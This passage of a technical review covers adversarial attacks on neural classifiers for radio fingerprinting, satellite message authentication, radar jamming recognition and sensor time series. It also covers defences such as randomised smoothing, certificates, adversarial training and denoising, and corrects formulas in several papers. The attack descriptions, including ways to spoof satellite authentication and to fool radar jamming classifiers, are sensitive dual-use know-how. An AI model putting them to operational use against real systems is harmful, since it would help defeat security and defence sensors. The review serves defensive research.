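More recent experiments use recordings of real radios. In *Adversarial Attacks Against Deep Learning-Based Radio Frequency Fingerprint Identification*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) recorded commercial LoRa transmitters, low-power radios common in networks of small sensors, from two metres away in an office. Three types of neural network learned to tell ten transmitters apart with over 92% accuracy. A PGD perturbation 30 dB below the signal cut one network's accuracy from 97.6% to 5.2%.

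A universal perturbation still caused errors on 81.7% of transmissions when the attacker had trained a different network on different transmitters and had to attack in real time on later days. The maximum is about 90%, because a strong universal perturbation makes every transmission look as if it came from the same radio, and with ten radios that answer is right a tenth of the time.

Ma and colleagues used real recordings but added the perturbation digitally to a processed spectrogram, after the receiver had synchronised the signal and corrected its frequency. They chose this as the worst case for the defender. A transmitted perturbation would have to survive the channel and then those processing steps, and its strength in the spectrogram is not a direct measure of the radio power it would need.

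Smailes, Köhler and colleagues (2025), in *SATversary*, included radio hardware in their attack on SatIQ, a system that checks whether a message came from an Iridium communications satellite by comparing its fingerprint with a stored example. They connected two programmable radios by cable through a channel emulator, a device that imitates the fading and echoes of real radio paths. One setting represented open countryside with a direct line of sight, and another a dense city without one. They also tested the attack with the cable alone.

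Their first attack was a jamming signal designed to make the system reject genuine messages. They computed it with full knowledge of the network, but used up to 100 different messages and random phases so that it would not depend on one message or on exact synchronisation. They also filtered out unrealistic frequencies. The system rejected half the genuine messages when the jamming signal was 30 to 40 dB weaker than the satellite's signal. Random noise caused as many errors only when it was about 3 dB weaker than the satellite's signal, so the designed signal needed roughly 500 to 5,000 times less power. The choice of channel made little difference.

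This result is consistent with the failure of the 2018 attack in Kim and colleagues' channel, because that attack was fitted to one signal at one phase, while Smailes and colleagues designed theirs to work across many. Their power ratios also apply at the receiver, so an attacker would still have to make up for losses on the way. The emulator test was more conclusive than RAND's radio test, in which static prevented even unaltered speech from being transcribed.

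The second attack needed more precision. An attacker can replay a genuine message, but their radio adds its own fingerprint. Smailes and colleagues trained a network to alter the message before transmission so that the alteration would cancel out this fingerprint. They measured the equal error rate, which is the error rate when the system is set to reject genuine messages as often as it accepts false ones. A rate of 50% would mean that the system was guessing.

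| Channel | Equal error rate, plain replay (%) | Equal error rate, altered replay (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Cable only | 39.1 | 41.9 |
| Countryside, line of sight | 26.4 | 39.8 |
| Dense city, no line of sight | 26.4 | 26.5 |

In the city channel, altering the message barely helped the attacker. Causing an error of any kind is easier than making a system accept one particular identity, and these results suggest that a bad channel widens the difference.

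### Fooling a network and deceiving a sensor

The attacks on car radars showed that even a radar that uses no AI can report an object that does not exist. A jammer records the radar's pulse and sends back delayed copies, which the receiver compresses into sharp peaks like real echoes. A delay of 10 microseconds makes the false object appear 1.5 km farther away than the jammer.

Xing, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Digital Deception and Physical Fidelity*, used a simulation to study a jammer that tries to deceive a radar with false echoes and also fool the network the radar uses to identify the type of jamming. Identifying the type could help the radar choose a countermeasure. The jammer adds a perturbation to its signal so that the network misidentifies the type, but the perturbation must not spoil the false echoes, which are the purpose of the jamming.

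The team simulated ten types of jamming and trained nine networks, each of which recognised them with over 98% accuracy. Their attack computes a perturbation on one network while averaging over random time shifts, phase shifts and added noise. On average, it fooled the other networks 67% of the time, compared with 57% for the best earlier method.

Xing and colleagues tested the effect of the channel by using 256 perturbed signals to attack the same network they had used to compute the perturbations. They shifted the signals by up to 30 of 2,000 samples, and rotated their phase by up to half a cycle in either direction. The new attack succeeded every time, while the success rate of older methods fell to about 72% at some settings.

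The team then put one perturbed signal through simulated pulse compression. The highest false peak lost no strength, but the background rose by 5.8 dB, to nearly four times its former power. They consider this tolerable for the radar's detector. However, many detectors set their threshold relative to the background, so the rise could hide weaker false echoes. An operator might also notice the higher background.

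If this radar had no neural network, the false echoes would still appear, but the perturbation would have no effect. Showing that a radar reports false objects is therefore not evidence of a weakness in its AI. To find such a weakness, an experimenter would have to compare perturbed false echoes with unmodified ones and with ones that carry random noise of the same power.

The distinction is less clear when a learned algorithm forms the radar image itself. *Adversarial Robustness of Near-Field Millimeter-Wave Imaging under Waveform-Domain Attacks* (2026) examines this case for short-range radar, in which the attacker transmits from a second radar. It uses measured data to simulate attacks that hide an object in the image or replace it with another. If such an attack succeeds, a human analyst also sees the false image.

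### What simulated channels leave untested

Researchers often design and test an attack with the same model of the channel. Xing and colleagues tested their perturbations against time shifts, phase shifts and noise, the same kinds of distortion they had averaged over when designing them. When Kim and colleagues limited the attacker's knowledge of the channel, the attacker still knew its exact statistics. Good results in such tests show that an attack works despite the distortions its designers expected, but a real channel may add others. Xing and colleagues say their simulation omits overlapping echoes from complex terrain and the spread of Doppler shifts from fast-moving platforms. They plan to test the attack on radio hardware in the open air.

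Computation time is another obstacle. Their method takes about 0.8 seconds to compute a perturbation for one signal, while a jammer may have to respond within microseconds. An attacker can prepare a universal perturbation in advance, but it usually needs more power. In the LoRa experiments, with perturbations 40 dB below the signal, PGD succeeded almost every time against two of the networks, while a universal perturbation succeeded about 80% of the time against one and 60% against the other.

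The channel emulator used for the satellite tests captures more than a software simulation does, because the signal passes through real transmitting and receiving circuits. It also let the team run the tests without breaking broadcasting rules. But the signal travels through a cable, so the tests leave out antennas and interference from other transmitters. LoRa radios and Iridium satellites also may not resemble the radars and military radios that a defence system has to recognise. Xing and colleagues simulated their data because real recordings of radar jamming are classified.

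In the field, an attacker usually cannot see the classifier's output, so they cannot tell whether the perturbation arrived intact or how much power it needs. Smailes and colleagues expect that such an attacker might use more power than necessary as a precaution, which would make the attack easier to detect.

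## What counts as a small change in a time series

Unlike radio signals, for which engineers can measure perturbations in decibels, readings of temperature, pressure or vibration have no common scale, and researchers have mostly borrowed the limits used for photographs. One such limit caps the change to any single value, as ε does in FGSM. Another caps the Euclidean distance between the original series x and the altered series x′:

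‖x − x′‖ = √(Σₜ (xₜ − x′ₜ)²)

These limits compare the two series reading by reading. In a stream of 10,000 readings, moving every reading by 0.01 gives a Euclidean distance of 1, and so does moving a single reading by 1. The first change could be ordinary sensor noise, but the second may be physically impossible, for instance if it would require a heavy engine block to heat up and cool down within a millisecond. A cap on the change to each reading would exclude the spike but let every reading jump up and down by the full amount, which few sensors do.

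Euclidean distance can make a small shift in time look like a large change. The series (0,0,1,0,0) and (0,1,0,0,0) contain the same pulse, one step apart. They differ by 1 in two places, so their Euclidean distance is √2, or about 1.41. Deleting the pulse gives (0,0,0,0,0), which is only 1 away from the first series, so by this measure removing the pulse is a smaller change than recording it one step early.

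### Dynamic time warping

Dynamic time warping (DTW) allows for such shifts by letting one reading pair with several neighbouring readings in the other series. To compute it for two series a and b, software fills in a grid. The entry D(i, j) is the lowest total squared difference for aligning the first i readings of a with the first j readings of b:

D(i, j) = (aᵢ − bⱼ)² + min{D(i−1, j), D(i, j−1), D(i−1, j−1)}

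The grid starts from D(0, 0) = 0, and every other entry with a zero index is infinite. For two series of length n, the DTW distance is √D(n, n). The grid for the two pulses is as follows.

| | b₁ = 0 | b₂ = 1 | b₃ = 0 | b₄ = 0 | b₅ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a₁ = 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| a₂ = 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| a₃ = 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| a₄ = 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| a₅ = 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

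The last entry is 0, so the DTW distance is 0. The best alignment pairs the first two zeros of a with the first zero of b, then pulse with pulse, then the remaining zeros. Deleting the pulse still gives a distance of 1.

The dynamic time warping (DTW) distance is never larger than the Euclidean distance, because DTW always allows readings to be paired one to one. An attacker can therefore make a wider range of changes under a DTW limit than under a Euclidean limit of the same size. Without a restriction on which readings can be paired, a pulse can move from one end of the recording to the other without increasing the DTW distance, so software usually pairs readings only if they are at most w steps apart.

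Whether a time shift is harmless depends on the task. In active sonar, a later echo means a more distant object. In a gearbox, the rhythm of a knock may show which part is damaged. Some of these timing changes would count as small under dynamic time warping (DTW).

### Attacks and the limits they use

| Type of attack | What the limit restricts | A doubtful change it allows |
|---|---|---|
| Point by point | The change to each reading, or the Euclidean distance | Rapid jumps at every reading |
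| Smooth | Also how much the perturbation varies from one reading to the next | A slow false trend |
| Local | The stretch of the series that may change | An abrupt event within that stretch |
| Statistical | Changes in the mean, standard deviation and similar features | The same readings in another order |
| DTW | The distance after alignment | A different delay or rhythm |
| Generative | Usually the change to each reading | Rapid jumps at every reading |

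Early attacks changed a series point by point. In *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Neural Networks for Time Series Classification*, Fawaz, Forestier and colleagues (2019) used FGSM and an iterated version of it to attack a ResNet on 85 datasets from the UCR archive, a public collection of labelled time series. According to *Deep learning for time series classification* (2020), which describes the same tests, FGSM reduced accuracy by 43.2% on average and the iterated version by 56.89%. The attacks were less effective on short series. One of the most resistant datasets had only 24 readings per series, as one would expect if the attacks work by adding up many small effects.

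FGSM shifts values up or down by equal steps, which often produces a visible sawtooth. *Boosting Certified Robustness for Time Series Classification with Efficient Self-Ensemble* (Dong, Li and colleagues, 2024) traces the later attacks that use smooth changes to try to avoid detection. *TSadv*, a black-box attack from 2022, makes only local changes.

Belkhouja and Doppa (2022), in *Adversarial Framework with Certified Robustness for Time-Series Domain via Statistical Features*, questioned whether a series keeps its true class when it is changed within the borrowed limits. In one dataset of chlorine readings, some series from different classes were within a Euclidean distance of 0.3 of each other, about the size of a typical FGSM perturbation in their tests. A perturbation of that size could turn a series into a genuine example of another class, which would make the network's new answer correct.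 The overlap does not prove this happened, because a perturbation may point away from the neighbouring class.

The TSA-STAT attack transforms the series with a polynomial, such as x′ = a₀ + a₁x + a₂x². It searches for coefficients that produce a chosen wrong label while keeping the mean, standard deviation and other summary features close to their original values. On two datasets of human movement, it succeeded at least 70% of the time in most settings. Attacks computed on a convolutional network succeeded against two recurrent networks between about 5% and 89% of the time, depending on the dataset.

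Belkhouja and Doppa also argue that using polynomials allows more attacks than adding a perturbation. The choice makes no difference for a single series, because any altered series equals the original plus some perturbation. It matters only when an attacker reuses the same polynomial coefficients on many series.

Statistical limits have a serious gap because the features don't depend on the order of the readings. A shuffled recording has the same mean, standard deviation, skewness and kurtosis as the original. *Dynamic Time Warping based Adversarial Framework for Time-Series Domain* (Belkhouja, Yan and Doppa, 2022) instead limits the dynamic time warping distance, which takes order into account. It searches along randomly chosen alignments to find varied attacks.

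A recent generative attack returns to a cap on each reading. Baronov, Vorobev and colleagues (2026), in *GENADA*, trained a second network, G, to produce perturbations directly. After training, the attack is

x′ = x + ε · sign(G(x))

GENADA needs one pass through its generator, G, and no gradients from the target, so it is faster than iterated FGSM. The team tested it on three two-class UCR datasets against three types of network. Across the nine combinations, GENADA changed an average of 71% of the target's predictions, with results ranging from 18.5% to 97.3%. Iterated FGSM averaged 80% and single-step FGSM 48%. The comparison favours GENADA somewhat, because the team reported the best of several generators for each combination.

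The attack budget was 0.3 to 0.4 on normalised data. If normalising gave each series a standard deviation of 1, as is usual, the attack moved every reading by 0.3 to 0.4 standard deviations. The perturbation then had 9–16% of the signal's power, which is not small. Baronov and colleagues found visible high-frequency artefacts in many FGSM attacks, and GENADA's perturbations were smoother in some cases but more noticeable in others.

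GENADA's speed could help in attacks on live data, where computing time was an obstacle for the simulated radar jammer of Xing and colleagues. But G takes the whole series as input, so the perturbation to the first reading may depend on the last. An attacker would also have to delay the data, predict it, or use a generator that needs only past readings.

### A budget based on measured noise

*Adversarial Robustness of Time-Series Classification for Crystal Collimator Alignment* (Fink, Fernandez Adiego and colleagues, 2026) bases its perturbation budget on the noise of the actual sensors. At the particle physics laboratory CERN, bent crystals steer stray particles out of the Large Hadron Collider's beam. To align a crystal, operators rotate it while two monitors measure beam losses, and a neural network checks successive windows of the readings for signs of alignment.

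Fluctuations in the beam affect both monitors at once, while electronic noise affects each separately. The team therefore gave the perturbation on channel c at time t two parts:

δ(t, c) = ε_shared(c) · u(t) + ε_own(c) · v(t, c)

The attacker chooses u and v between −1 and 1, and u must be the same for both channels. Based on normal recordings, the team limited the shared part to 10% of a channel's standard deviation and the separate part to 2%. They considered these limits a conservative upper bound on plausible fluctuations.

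The network was 93.9% accurate on 296 unaltered windows. PGD failed to change the answer on 79.4% of windows at this budget, 87.2% at half the budget and 39.2% at twice the budget. Conclusions about this network therefore depend heavily on how well the team measured the noise. When the attack could change the two channels independently, up to the same maximum of 12%, it failed on 66.9% of windows, so ignoring the link between the sensors made the network look more fragile.

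Processing the data before classification caused a larger error. CERN's software rescales each window to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, then pads the start with zeros to reach 630 readings. Attack libraries normally edit the data after such steps. The edited window may then have a mean other than 0 or non-zero values in the padding, which the software could never produce. An attack of this kind appeared to fail on only 9.5% of windows. When the team checked the altered windows against the real processing and their limits, the failure rate rose to 76.7%. Many time-series systems rescale each window, so published results for other systems may contain the same error.

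Fink and colleagues also attacked a full recording. Successive windows overlap, so a reading that appears in several windows must carry the same perturbation in all of them. On one recording, a single perturbation hid the correct alignment across a run of consecutive windows. Requiring several detections in a row therefore does not guarantee protection.

With the same settings, PGD from a second software library failed on 83.8% of windows, compared with 79.4% for the first. Neither figure guarantees robustness, because a better attack might succeed where both failed. Proving that no attack exists is difficult for this system because verification tools need special approximations to handle the rescaling of each window.

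### Randomised smoothing

Certified robustness means a proof that no change within a stated size limit can alter the model's answer on a given input. The most widely used method for large networks is randomised smoothing, which Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter developed in its standard form in 2019. It makes many copies of the input, adds random noise to each, classifies them and returns the most common label.

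Suppose the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ at every reading, and the most common label has probability at least p, which is more than one half. *Quadratic Advantage with Quantum Randomized Smoothing Applied to Time-Series Analysis* (2024) gives the radius within which the answer cannot change as

r = σ Φ⁻¹(p)

Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution, so Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28. The formula comes from the worst case, in which a flat boundary separates the labels. If a share p of the noisy copies falls on the correct side, the boundary is σΦ⁻¹(p) from the original input.

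The proof holds for any network design, but it applies only to the voting procedure, not to the network on its own. It covers every perturbation of Euclidean size below r, including ones that no sensor could produce.

For example, suppose σ is 0.5 and 900 of 1,000 noisy copies receive the same label. The true probability may be lower than 0.9, so the developer uses a statistical lower bound. At 99.9% confidence this is about 0.866, which gives r = 0.5 × 1.108 ≈ 0.55. For a series of 166 readings, this radius covers a change of 0.04 to every reading or 0.55 to a single one. It does not cover moving the pulse in (0,0,1,0,0) by one step, which has a Euclidean size of 1.41. Even if all 1,000 copies agreed, the radius would still be too small, at 1.23, because the lower bound would be 0.993.

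A larger σ can increase the radius, but more noise hides information. Dong and colleagues measured this trade-off on six UCR datasets. The table gives results for one convolutional network on the chlorine data, which has three classes and 166 readings per series, and on CricketX, a motion dataset with 12 classes and 300 readings.

| Noise σ | Chlorine: average radius | Chlorine: accuracy (%) | CricketX: average radius | CricketX: accuracy (%) |
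|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.14 | 82.1 | 0.23 | 82.3 |
| 0.2 | 0.19 | 74.6 | 0.44 | 83.3 |
| 0.4 | 0.24 | 59.5 | 0.81 | 83.1 |
| 0.8 | 0.82 | 56.1 | 1.46 | 82.3 |
| 1.6 | 3.23 | 54.8 | 2.08 | 78.5 |

On CricketX, the certified radius grew ninefold while accuracy fell by about four percentage points. On the chlorine data, the largest radius came with the lowest accuracy. A network that gave every series the same label would be perfectly robust, and the smoothed network seems to have been approaching this on the chlorine data, where accuracy levelled off near 55% with three classes. A certified radius guarantees only that the label stays the same, even if it is wrong, so the radius means little without the accuracy.

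Dong and colleagues enlarged some radii by training a network on series with 10% of the readings set to zero, then averaging its outputs over five fixed patterns of missing readings. On the chlorine data at σ = 0.4, the average radius rose from 0.24 to about 0.54 with little change in accuracy. Training took about a fifth as long as training five separate networks. The method worked less well on a recurrent network, which was more sensitive to missing readings.

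They also attacked the smoothed networks with PGD. On the chlorine data, a perturbation of Euclidean size 0.25 fooled an ordinary network on 98% of series. Smoothing at σ = 0.4 lowered the rate to 55%, and averaging over patterns of missing readings lowered it to about 25%. At size 1.0, the attack still fooled the best of these networks on 84% of series.

*Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness* (2024) identifies computing time as the method's main weakness. Dong and colleagues ran the network on 1,000 noisy copies of each series, and averaging over five patterns raised the total to 5,000 runs. A monitor that checked ten windows a second would need 50,000 runs a second. That might be acceptable for a small network on a ground station but would be harder on an aircraft or a drone.

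### A certificate from statistical features

Belkhouja and Doppa wanted a guarantee in terms of the features that TSA-STAT limits. They describe their certificate as covering every altered series whose mean, on each channel, is within δ of the original's. No useful classifier could satisfy this, because it would have to give the same label to all series with the same mean on each channel. Series from different classes can have the same means, and if the developer normalises each series, every mean is 0.

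Their proof covers a narrower case. It compares two sets of noisy copies of a series. In one, the noise has a mean of 0, and in the other it has a constant offset μ on each channel. If p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities of the two most common labels, the published condition for the most common label to stay the same is

max|μ|² ≤ max over α of (2 / (α · S)) · K(α, p₁, p₂)

where S is the sum of all the entries in the noise's covariance matrix Σ, and K is a positive quantity that grows as the gap between p₁ and p₂ widens. If correct, this would guarantee that adding a constant to a channel does not change the majority vote over noisy copies. It would not cover a perturbation that varies over time.

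The formula also contains an error. The difference between two Gaussian distributions with the same covariance depends on μᵀΣ⁻¹μ, but the proof omits the inverse and uses μᵀΣμ, so the certified offset shrinks as the noise grows, when it should grow too. Dong and colleagues use a formula from the same earlier work by Li and colleagues, and theirs correctly has the noise variance in the numerator. With one channel and a noise variance of 0.1, a value Belkhouja and Doppa used, Belkhouja and Doppa's formula gives an offset at least ten times too large.

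They report, for example, that about 28% of test series in a set of phone accelerometer recordings had a certified bound of at least 1. Such figures are unreliable until they are recomputed. The procedure also uses the observed label frequencies directly, without allowing for sampling error, although it ran up to 5,000 noisy copies of each of the two kinds. The team extended the certificate to the root mean square, skewness and kurtosis, but a constant offset doesn't change skewness or kurtosis, so the proof gives no information about either.

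A corrected version could still be useful, because a badly calibrated sensor often adds a roughly constant offset. If the average level can be discarded, a simpler solution is to subtract each window's mean before classification, as CERN's software does. This removes any constant offset exactly and needs no noisy copies. For an oil thermometer, however, the average level may be the most important information in the window.

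### A certificate in DTW distance

*Fortifying Time Series* (Liu, Alpcan and colleagues, 2026) presents the first certificate stated in DTW distance. It applies to anomaly detectors, which score each window and raise an alarm if the score exceeds a threshold. The method makes 1,000 noisy copies of a window, denoises them and takes the median of their scores. If a share p of the scores is on the same side of the threshold as the median, the decision cannot change within a Euclidean distance r = σΦ⁻¹(p) of the window, after allowing for sampling error.

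The next step is to find a DTW distance e small enough that every series within e of the original is also within r of it in Euclidean distance. Liu and colleagues draw an envelope around the series. At each time i, it runs from the lowest to the highest value found within w steps. The slack Δᵢ is the distance from xᵢ to the farther edge. A standard lower bound on DTW counts only the parts of the altered series that lie outside the envelope, so an attacker might use up all the slack without adding to the DTW distance. With R = √(Σ Δᵢ²) and M as the largest Δᵢ, the published radius is

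e = √(M² + r² − R²) − M if r > R, and e = 0 otherwise

This radius is too large in most cases. The proof assumes that an attacker who has used up the slack puts all the remaining change into the one reading with the most slack. Spreading it over the readings in proportion to their slack gives a smaller DTW bound. By the triangle inequality, a perturbation that extends d beyond the envelope has a total size of at most R + d, so the argument supports only

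e = r − R

If each of 50 readings has a slack of 0.1 and r is 1, then R is 0.71. The published formula gives 0.61, but the proof supports only 0.29. The correction does not change which windows are certified, because both formulas are positive exactly when r is greater than R.

The condition r > R excludes the example that motivates DTW. For (0,0,1,0,0) with w = 1, three readings have a slack of 1, so R = √3 ≈ 1.73. With the team's usual settings of σ = 0.5 and 1,000 noisy copies, r cannot exceed 1.23, so the method cannot certify this series. At their usual w = 4, it can certify a lone pulse in the middle of a window only if the pulse's height is below about 0.41. The method therefore works best on series that change slowly, for which stretching in time makes little difference.

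The team tested three detectors on eight datasets. The F1 score in the table penalises both missed anomalies and false alarms, and a perfect score is 1. This version counts a whole anomaly as found if the detector flags any part of it, which inflates the scores.

| Data and detector | F1 before | F1 after | Windows certified (%) | Average published radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NASA satellite telemetry, COUTA | 0.794 | 0.961 | 51.1 | 0.037 |
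| Mars rover telemetry, COUTA | 0.911 | 0.706 | 55.9 | 0.057 |
| Mars rover telemetry, TimesNet | 0.744 | 0.910 | 62.2 | 0.056 |
| NIPS-TS-SWAN, TimesNet | 0.770 | 0.773 | 10.6 | 0.013 |
| Card payments, COUTA | 0.192 | 0.003 | 99.9 | 0.232 |

On the card payment data, nearly every window had a certificate, but the detector had become useless. On other datasets, smoothing sometimes improved detection and sometimes made it worse. The rover data has 55 channels, so a window of 50 steps contains 2,750 values. A radius of 0.057 would cover a change of about 0.001 to every value, or of 0.057 to a single value. The corrected radii would be smaller still. For one detector, the team reports maximum radii above 2.2 on three datasets at σ = 0.5, but 1,000 noisy copies are too few to certify radii that large.

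Longer windows and more freedom to stretch reduced the share of windows with a certificate. On data from computer servers, the share fell from 94% for ten-step windows with w = 2 to 33% for 200-step windows with w = 10. More noise raised the share, but the F1 score on the same data fell from 0.673 at σ = 1 to 0.315 at σ = 2.

Liu and colleagues also ran a DTW attack with a budget of 1.0, well beyond most of the certified radii. On the rover data, the F1 score under attack was 0.694 without a defence, 0.672 with ordinary smoothing and 0.784 with their method. The improvement probably comes from using the median score and removing noise. It cannot come from the certificate, because calculating e does not change the detector's decisions.

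### Certified budgets and real faults

Sensor faults are often much larger than any of these certified budgets. The table gives the Euclidean size of four changes to a window of 50 readings that have been scaled to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

| Change | Euclidean size |
|---|---|
| Constant offset of 0.1 | 0.7 |
| Delay of one reading, in a sine wave that repeats every ten readings | 4.4 |
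| One spike of height 5 | 5.0 |
| Sensor stuck at the window's average value | 7.1 |

Smoothing with σ = 0.5 and 1,000 noisy copies could cover only the offset. Covering the delay would require noise with a standard deviation nearly 1.8 times the signal's, even if every copy received the same label. The broad movements in CricketX remained recognisable under almost that much noise, but the faint knock of a damaged gear tooth probably would not be.

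A guarantee that the system's answer stays the same may be undesirable when a sensor is stuck, because the readings no longer contain information about the machine. The system should report a fault instead of repeating its previous answer.

The budgets also describe deliberate tampering poorly. An intruder who controls the data link could replace the stream with an hour of normal readings recorded earlier, a change far outside any certified radius. Someone who can only heat or shake a sensor is more limited, because the readings must change at a physically possible rate and may have to agree with other channels. CERN's budget comes closest to describing these limits because it uses measured noise and links the channels, but it covers only ordinary fluctuations and provides no guarantee.

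These studies offer little direct evidence about the sensors that matter most in defence. The 85 datasets that Fawaz and colleagues attacked include two sets of engine noise, FordA and FordB, for diagnosing a car fault. The three studies of certificates describe no tests on sonar, gearbox vibration or aircraft engines. Spacecraft telemetry is probably the closest substitute, since it also combines many linked channels, but it provides little evidence about sonar or vibration, whose information lies in faint, rapid patterns that added noise could hide.

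## Which defences work on radar and sensor signals

Most defences lack the kind of proof that randomised smoothing provides. They include training the network on attacked data, changing the form of its input, cleaning the input, looking for signs of an attack, updating the network after deployment, and comparing several sensors. Their only evidence is test scores, which depend heavily on what the attacker in the test knew about the defence.

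### Adversarial training and the form of the input

Czerkawski and colleagues trained their two micro-Doppler networks in four ways: on ordinary recordings, on copies shifted in time, on PGD examples, and on shifted copies and PGD examples together. They did this with spectrograms as input and again with cadence-velocity diagrams. Each cell of the table gives the percentage accuracy on unaltered recordings, under the worst time shift, and under PGD, in that order. The shifts ran up to 20 steps of about 4 to 8 milliseconds each.

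| Input | Training | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spectrogram | Ordinary | 86 / 76 / 0 | 89 / 77 / 0 |
| Spectrogram | Shifted copies | 91 / 84 / 4 | 78 / 70 / 0 |
| Spectrogram | PGD examples | 79 / 58 / 20 | 84 / 78 / 40 |
| Spectrogram | Both | 90 / 81 / 32 | 84 / 74 / 35 |
| Cadence-velocity | Ordinary | 88 / 85 / 58 | 85 / 86 / 27 |
| Cadence-velocity | Shifted copies | 88 / 85 / 54 | 87 / 83 / 62 |
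| Cadence-velocity | PGD examples | 87 / 83 / 81 | 87 / 86 / 80 |
| Cadence-velocity | Both | 87 / 83 / 81 | 88 / 86 / 81 |

With spectrograms, adversarial training lowered network A's accuracy on late starts from 76% to 58%. Training on shifted copies did almost nothing against PGD. Combining the two methods gave network A its best balance. Network B did not benefit from shifted copies, perhaps because it is too small to learn from them.

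Cadence-velocity diagrams improved robustness even without adversarial training. With adversarial training added, both networks kept about 80% accuracy under PGD and 87% on unaltered recordings, without the usual loss of accuracy on clean data.

Part of the explanation is how the Fourier transform treats a delay. Let S(f) be the transform of one row of the spectrogram. Delaying the movement by τ seconds changes it to

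S(f) · exp(−j2πfτ)

The diagram keeps only |S(f)|, which a delay does not change because the exponential has a magnitude of 1, as long as the whole movement stays within the recording. A network trained on the diagrams therefore cannot rely on exactly when a movement happens, whereas the spectrogram networks seem to have done so.

Discarding phase also weakens some perturbations. A perturbation adds its transform D(f) to the signal's transform S(f), and the diagram records only the magnitude, |S + D|. If D is a tenth as large as S, it changes the magnitude by 10% when the two are in phase, but by only 0.5% when they are a quarter of a cycle apart. An attacker who computes gradients through the transform can choose the more damaging phase, so the diagram should protect less against attackers who know about it.

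The size of the benefit is uncertain because the two inputs may not have faced equally strong attacks. Czerkawski and colleagues capped each change at 0.1 but did not specify whether the cap for the diagrams applied before or after the Fourier transform. The transform adds up many values, so without rescaling, 128 noise-like values of size 1 give results of about √128, or 11. A cap of 0.1 on the diagram could therefore be about eleven times tighter relative to the data.

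A related defence for radio signals, by Sahay, Brinton and Love, combines networks trained on time and frequency versions of each signal. *Vision Transformer with Adversarial Indicator Token against Adversarial Attacks* (Zhang, Lambotharan and colleagues, 2025) describes it as designed for black-box attacks. That fits the idea that changing the representation helps most when the attacker does not allow for it, but it does not confirm the micro-Doppler result, which comes from one split of 1,752 recordings of human activities. A test on drones with a clearly stated attack budget would be more useful to a defence developer.

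Adversarial training also tends to protect only against the kind of attack used in training, as SMGAA's tests with added scatterers showed for SAR.

Developers can also automate the design of a SAR network. Search software builds and trains many candidate networks and keeps those that score best, and the score can include accuracy under attack. The score should cover more than one radar dataset, because a search that used only MSTAR could favour a design that is fragile on other images, as ResNet101 was in the tests by Chen and colleagues.

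### Cleaning the input

A denoising defence leaves the classifier unchanged and tries to remove the perturbation before classification. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A JiT-Based Denoising Defense Method Against Adversarial Examples*, built one for modulation classification. They assume that clean signals occupy a small, structured part of the space of all possible recordings, and that a perturbation pushes a signal out of it. To train a network to reverse this, they mix each clean signal x with random noise n:

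xₜ = t · x + (1 − t) · n

At t = 1 the mixture is the clean signal, and at t = 0 it is pure noise. The network receives the mixture and t, and learns to predict x. In use, it receives the incoming signal and a fixed t, called the "start time", and produces a cleaned signal in one pass. A lower start time corresponds to a noisier input, so the network changes the signal more.

The team tested the method on RadioML 2018.01A signals of 24 modulation types at an SNR of 10 dB. The table gives accuracy in per cent. The Carlini and Wagner attack searches for the smallest perturbation that causes an error.

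| Start time | Clean signals | PGD, budget 0.1 | PGD, budget 0.2 | Carlini and Wagner, strongest setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 37.7 | 39.0 | 36.7 | 36.3 |
| 0.80 | 53.5 | 45.0 | 38.6 | 46.7 |
| 0.85 | 70.0 | 42.3 | 37.1 | 61.3 |
| 0.90 | 80.4 | 37.9 | 34.1 | 70.7 |

At a start time of 0.70, the attacks barely changed accuracy, but the network had removed so much of the signal that accuracy was below 40% with or without them. Liu and colleagues chose 0.85 based on accuracy on both clean and attacked signals. They say the defence needs no information about the attack, but they chose the start time using results from the same attacks they then used to compare the defence with adversarial training.

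In that comparison, denoising did better than adversarial training against PGD by at least 20.6% in relative terms. At a budget of 0.1, this means that denoising scored 42% and adversarial training at most 35%. Under the strongest Carlini and Wagner setting, denoising scored 61% and adversarial training 32%. Denoising was also more accurate on clean signals, and its network took 1.2 hours to train on a graphics processor, compared with 14.7 hours for adversarial training.

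The large advantage against the Carlini and Wagner attack probably comes more from how the attack works than from the strength of the defence. The attack stops at a perturbation that barely causes an error, so even slight cleaning can undo it. An attacker who expected cleaning would make the perturbation larger.

Dong, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable Deep Learning Based Adversarial Defense for Automatic Modulation Classification*, delete the harmful parts of a signal instead of repairing them. A detector first decides whether the signal has been attacked. If it has, the method estimates how much each of the signal's 128 samples contributes to the correct answer, using the Shapley value, which is the average change in the network's score for the correct modulation type when that sample is added to each possible group of the others. Calculating this exactly would take far too long,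 so the team estimated it from gradients. They then removed the positions with the most negative average values and retrained the classifier on 2,000 attacked signals with the same positions missing.

On RadioML 2016.10A signals with signal-to-noise ratios above 7 dB, the detector passed about 97% of clean signals. At the largest perturbation, the full method raised accuracy by about 25% under FGSM, 34% under PGD and 51% under another iterated version of FGSM.

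The method needs labelled signals that have undergone the same attack, because the network cannot otherwise identify the samples that count against the correct answer. Dong and colleagues assume that the transmitter sends some of these signals in advance. A friendly transmitter could do this, but a military listener trying to identify an opponent's modulation would not receive them.

### Detecting an attack

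A detector only has to flag that the classifier's answer may be wrong, without recovering the right one, so that an operator or a different method can take over.

Zhang and colleagues built a detector into a modulation classifier. Their network is a transformer, which cuts the signal into short segments, represents each as a list of numbers called a token, and repeatedly combines information from all the tokens. Such a network usually has an additional token for the classification. The team added another, the indicator token, from which the network calculates whether the signal is clean or attacked. They trained both outputs together on clean signals and PGD examples, using the loss

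0.1 · L(classification) + 0.9 · L(detection)

They gave detection the larger weight because they wanted the network to concentrate on it.

The test used 1,000 signals from RadioML 2016.10A at an SNR of 10 dB and an attacked copy of each. The attacker had full knowledge of the network and tried to change the modulation type and avoid detection at the same time. The single-step attack in the table is a variant of FGSM that uses the gradient itself instead of its sign.

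| Attack | Perturbation relative to noise | Attacks detected (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Single step | −10 dB | 85 |
| Single step | 0 dB | 89 |
| PGD | −10 dB | 80 |
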